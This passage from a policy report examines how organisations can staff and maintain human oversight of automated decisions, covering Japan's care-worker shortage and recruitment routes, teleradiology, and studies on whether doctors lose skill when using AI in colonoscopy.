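A duty to supervise a system is easier to meet. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that refers doubtful cases to its staff and audits the rest could make a good argument that they can oversee the system, and the audit would give it figures to show a regulator. The same is probably true of the "supervision" of complaints under the Digital Services Act. Waymo-style remote assistance fits this duty less well, because staff who respond only to requests may not notice a vehicle that behaves oddly but sends no request. Japan's requirement to monitor Level 4 vehicles remotely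 is closer to real supervision, but it limits how many vehicles one person can handle.

If the duty to review each case covers only decisions that hurt someone, the insurer can let the software approve claims alone and have a person review every refusal, which costs less. If it refuses one claim in ten, the 100,000 reviews a year would take about seven people at five minutes each. Reviewers would not see wrong approvals, but the insurer would pay for them and so has a reason to audit them. Cigna's doctors also signed only the rejections, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each, a speed at which one person could get through all 100,000 in under a week.

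## Recruiting reviewers and keeping them skilled

Triage, audits and second checkers let an organisation manage with fewer reviewers, but they don't help a care worker who is alone with sixty alerts and has to walk to each room. Care homes need more people on duty. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) expects the country to need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022, which would mean adding roughly 32,000 a year. Japan can recruit them abroad and among older people, or hire assistants to take over chores. Hospitals can also send some of their checking to reviewers elsewhere.

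### Workers from abroad

Foreign care workers enter Japan by four main routes. The headcounts below are rounded government figures for the end of 2024.

| Route | Main requirement | Length of stay | Care workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic partnership agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam | Nursing or care training at home, then study for Japan's national care exam | About four years, longer after passing | 3,000 |
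| "Care" residence status | A pass in the national care exam | Renewable without limit | 12,000 |
| Technical Intern Training | Basic Japanese | Up to five years | 15,000–20,000 |
| Specified Skilled Worker | Tests in care skills and Japanese | Up to five years | 44,000 |

The total was a little under 80,000, about twice the number in 2022. Growth of nearly 20,000 a year would supply well over half of the 32,000 that Japan needs. Most of the growth came from the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which about 55,000 care workers held by June 2025. In 2024 the Cabinet capped that visa at 135,000 care workers over five years, so the legal limit is not yet the obstacle.

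The growth will probably slow, because workers also leave. In the long run, the number of foreign workers settles at the number who arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 25,000 arrive each year, the total levels off at 125,000 if they stay an average of five years and at 200,000 if they stay eight. Helping workers pass the national exam, which lets them stay permanently, may therefore raise the total as much as recruiting more of them.

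The trainee scheme was officially meant to pass on skills to poorer countries, and it mostly tied trainees to one employer. In April 2027, the Employment for Skill Development system will replace it. The new system will openly recruit for occupations with shortages and aim to bring workers up to the Specified Skilled level in three years. Workers who meet skill and language conditions will be able to change employers within their field after one or two years. This lets them leave a bad workplace, but a rural home may train someone for two years and then lose them to a better-paid job in Tokyo.

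A new arrival also isn't ready to be a reviewer immediately, because she has to read the care record, judge whether a restless resident is in pain, and may have to phone a doctor in Japanese at night. The trainee rules require extra safeguards before a trainee works at night, so a home can't simply have a newcomer work the night shift alone. Experienced foreign workers are better prepared, and those who pass the national exam hold the same qualification as their Japanese colleagues.

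Recruiting abroad can also move a shortage from one country to another. The World Health Organization's Global Code of Practice, adopted by its member states in 2010, discourages active recruitment of health workers from developing countries with critical shortages. The code is voluntary and does not call for stopping individuals from migrating. In 2023 the organisation listed 55 countries that need particular protection, including Nepal but not Indonesia, the Philippines or Vietnam. All four send care workers to Japan. The code was written mainly for doctors and nurses, and a trained nurse can still use a care visa to leave a hospital at home for a job in Japan that uses only part of her training.

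### Older workers and care assistants

Japanese employers must let staff work until 65 if they wish, and since 2021 they have also been legally expected to try to offer work until 70. An experienced care worker who postpones retirement is the most useful recruit for oversight, because she already knows the residents and can judge an alert. But many people in their late sixties want shorter hours and no night shifts.

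Older people without care experience can start as paid assistants. Prefectures employ recruiters to find them through local welfare councils and seniors' social gatherings, and in fiscal 2018 a government council proposed recruiting retired police officers and soldiers. In the health ministry's 2025 survey, 39.0% of responding providers (2,682 of 6,875) used paid assistants. The share among all providers is probably lower, because the survey oversampled facilities that claim technology payments, and the higher payment requires this kind of division of labour.

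| Task | Share of providers with assistants |
|---|---|
| Cleaning, tidying and rubbish | 84.1% |
| Changing linen and making beds | 68.7% |
| Preparing and clearing meals and snacks | 58.2% |
| Disinfection and infection control | 45.4% |
| Talking with residents | 43.6% |
| Preparing for baths | 30.2% |
| Helping with physical care under direction | 19.5% |

Among providers with assistants, 78.5% said the arrangement had eased the physical strain on care workers, and 72.7% said care workers could concentrate on specialised care. Only about 29% said it had helped them keep staff.

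The measured effect on working time is much smaller than those answers suggest. In trials at 38 facilities, care workers spent about 8 minutes less per shift on indirect work and about 9 minutes more on direct care. They could have answered one more alert in the time saved, but on average they spent all of it with residents. That may be good for the residents, although it leaves nobody freer to respond to alerts. The saving rose with the hours assistants worked, so a home that hired more of them could expect to save more than 8 minutes per shift.

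Moving chores to assistants can therefore free up time for oversight without adding anyone qualified to do it. If the only care worker on a floor is bathing a resident when an alert arrives, an assistant making beds next door can look into the room and call for help, but usually can't decide whether the resident needs a nurse. Assistants also do little for the night shift, because most of the chores are done during the day.

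Some assistants could do more. Of the 40 assistants in one set of trials, about 60% were 60 or older, ten had a care or medical qualification, and 30% had worked in care before. A former care worker might be able to handle alerts again after a refresher course, if the pay made it worthwhile.

Assistants may also face competition from robots. The government wants 700,000 AI robots in care by 2040 and plans to start with record-keeping, serving meals and cleaning rooms. If that works, the robots would take over many of the assistants' jobs before they replaced care workers, and someone would have to supervise the robots.

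### Reading scans from another place

Radiology has the longest experience of sending work to reviewers elsewhere. In teleradiology, a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist in another city or country, who reads it and sends back a report. If the case is urgent, the report arrives within an hour or so.

Its main advantage is that hospitals can share reviewers. Suppose ten small hospitals each produce four urgent scans a night, and each scan takes 15 minutes to read. If every hospital kept its own radiologist on duty for ten hours a night, each would need about three people working 1,200 hours a year, or about 30 in total. Two radiologists in a shared office could read all 40 scans and be busy only half the time. Staffing those two posts would take about six people, so the hospitals would need about 24 fewer radiologists to cover the same nights.

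Time zones help as well. British hospitals send some night scans to companies whose UK-registered radiologists work in Australia, where it is daytime. A radiologist who is wide awake will probably read scans more reliably than one at the end of a night shift.

Licensing limits how many extra people this brings in. The radiologists in Australia still need British registration, and reading a scan for a Japanese hospital generally requires a Japanese medical licence. EU law treats telemedicine as taking place where the provider is established, which makes it easier to work across borders within the EU. A country that accepted any foreign licence would have far more reviewers to choose from, but its regulator couldn't discipline the ones licensed abroad.

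Payment rules can cancel out the saving. In the 2000s, American hospitals began sending night scans to American-licensed radiologists in cities such as Sydney. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, doesn't pay for care outside the country, so the overseas radiologist often wrote a preliminary report and a radiologist in the United States read the scan again in the morning. The hospitals' own staff got more sleep, but the hospitals paid for two readings.

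A remote radiologist may not have the patient's earlier scans and can't easily discuss the case with the surgeon. If something goes wrong, the hospital, the company and the radiologist can each blame the others. A contract can make accountability manageable by naming in advance the person who answers for the final report and giving that person access to the full record.

The same approach would suit loan files and insurance claims, which contain most of what a reviewer needs. In a care home, though, a remote nurse could do no more than look at a bedroom camera and tell the care worker which resident to visit first.

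### How much of the Japanese care gap this could close

A rough calculation under three sets of assumptions shows how much of the gap of 570,000 foreign workers, older workers and assistants could fill by 2040.

- **Foreign workers.** The number in 2040 is yearly arrivals multiplied by average stay: 20,000 × 6 years in the cautious case, 25,000 × 8 in the middle one and 30,000 × 10 in the optimistic one. About 40,000 were already part of the 2022 workforce, so the calculation subtracts them.
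- **Older care workers.** About 2% of the 2022 workforce, or 43,000 people, retire each year. A quarter, half or all of them stay for two more years at half their previous hours.
- **Assistants.** The 61% of providers without assistants hire some, which saves each care worker 4, 8 or 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The calculation applies this to 61% of the 2.72 million workers needed.

| Source | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
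|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign workers | 80,000 | 160,000 | 260,000 |
| Older care workers | 11,000 | 22,000 | 43,000 |
| Time saved by assistants, in workers | 14,000 | 28,000 | 83,000 |
| Total | 105,000 | 210,000 | 386,000 |
| Share of the gap | 18% | 37% | 68% |

The figures for arrivals, stays and retirements are guesses, although the middle case for foreign workers looks reasonable given recent growth. The figure for assistants is based on the trials but is generous, because many providers visit people at home, where an assistant can take over less of the work.

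The calculation also assumes that the number of Japanese care workers would otherwise stay level. If it fell by about 8% by 2040, as Shiga Prefecture projects for its own care workforce, the gap would grow to about 750,000 workers and the middle case would close 28% of it. Japan would still have to close the rest by raising pay, making care work more efficient or providing less care. Immigration matters most by far, so a government that relies mainly on assistants and postponed retirement will probably fall well short.

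### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Recruiting reviewers helps little if they get worse at spotting errors. The best-known evidence that AI can cause this comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

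Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. This table, calculated from the study's counts, shows that the centres differed a great deal.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
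|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. This could have happened because the AI made good doctors careless, or because those centres' rates were high that autumn by chance. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so it can't separate the two explanations.

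The timing is a bigger problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

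The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, we would expect the AI to make up for more of it. A different mix of patients or busier doctors would explain low rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trials of AI exaggerate its benefit because the doctors in the comparison group have already become less skilled. Their data fit either explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so the additional missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

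If workload was the cause, the result would not be evidence about AI, but it would still be relevant to oversight as a measured example of reviewers missing more when they have more cases.

Critics also question whether losing some unaided skill is always bad. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

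A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
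|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

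The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors had it only on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

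On present evidence, experienced doctors therefore seem unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill, but a temporary lapse in attention seems plausible. Such a lapse is still a problem for oversight, because when AI fails without warning, the reviewer will be someone who was relying on it the day before, like the doctors in Poland. The evidence is thin, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on the question in only one study, the Polish one.

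### Who learns the job if AI does the junior work

Experienced reviewers learned by doing the work they now review. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting contracts. A lawyer who starts out this way may never learn to notice a missing clause.

The effect on numbers would take years to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 trainees a year, who need five years to become competent and then work for twenty. It has 20,000 competent members. If employers halve their intake because AI does the junior work, that number stays the same for five years while earlier trainees finish. It then falls by 500 a year, to 17,500 ten years after the cut and 10,000 after twenty-five. Employers who notice the shortage and restore their intake have to wait another five years for the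 extra trainees to become competent reviewers.

Employers may be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to that of less exposed workers. Other causes could explain part of this, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Some professions also have plenty of applicants. British radiology has eleven for each training post, so the number of future radiologists depends mainly on how many posts the government funds.

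Beginners who do get hired may learn less if they use AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students an AI chatbot for maths practice. These students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without the chatbot, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found a similar effect among programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. Those with AI help scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most.

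The evidence from colonoscopy is more reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI with others who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, although the study included only six doctors. A polyp detector may be good for training because it shows the trainee where to look while she does the examination herself, whereas the chatbot in the Turkish study could do the whole exercise for the student.

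In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. They worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps, and then miss the flat growths that the software detects poorly.

### Practising without the AI

The usual proposal is to schedule some work without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. Reviewers, too, may need to practise judgement more than routine technique.

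Regular practice need not add much work. AI cut the number of readings in the Swedish breast screening trial by 44%. If two radiologists read a tenth of the scans without AI, as they did before, the number of readings would still fall by about 40%. But radiologists in the trial found more cancers with AI, so the women in that tenth would get a worse check.

Radiologists can avoid this by recording their own judgement before looking at the AI's marks. They practise on real cases, and every patient still benefits from the software. But this method takes longer per scan and doesn't work well in colonoscopy, where the doctor can't easily examine the whole bowel twice.

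Simulation carries no risk to patients. Trainees can read thousands of old scans with known outcomes, including scans of rare cancers they might otherwise wait years to see. Simulation can't replace all junior work, because trainees can't learn from old scans how to question a patient or disagree with a surgeon.

Planted test cases measure whether the practice is working. Britain's breast screening programme has long sent its readers sets of test scans so that they can compare their answers with the known results and with their colleagues' answers. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that measures only how doctors perform with AI might not notice that they had got worse until the software failed.

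All of this takes paid hours from people who are already scarce. If 69 reviewers each gave up 5% of their reviewing time for practice, the insurer would need about four more to check the same number of claims. Training is harder to arrange in care homes, since a worker who is alone at night can't leave the floor. New staff could make rounds with an experienced colleague before relying on the sensors, but that requires a second person on the night shift.
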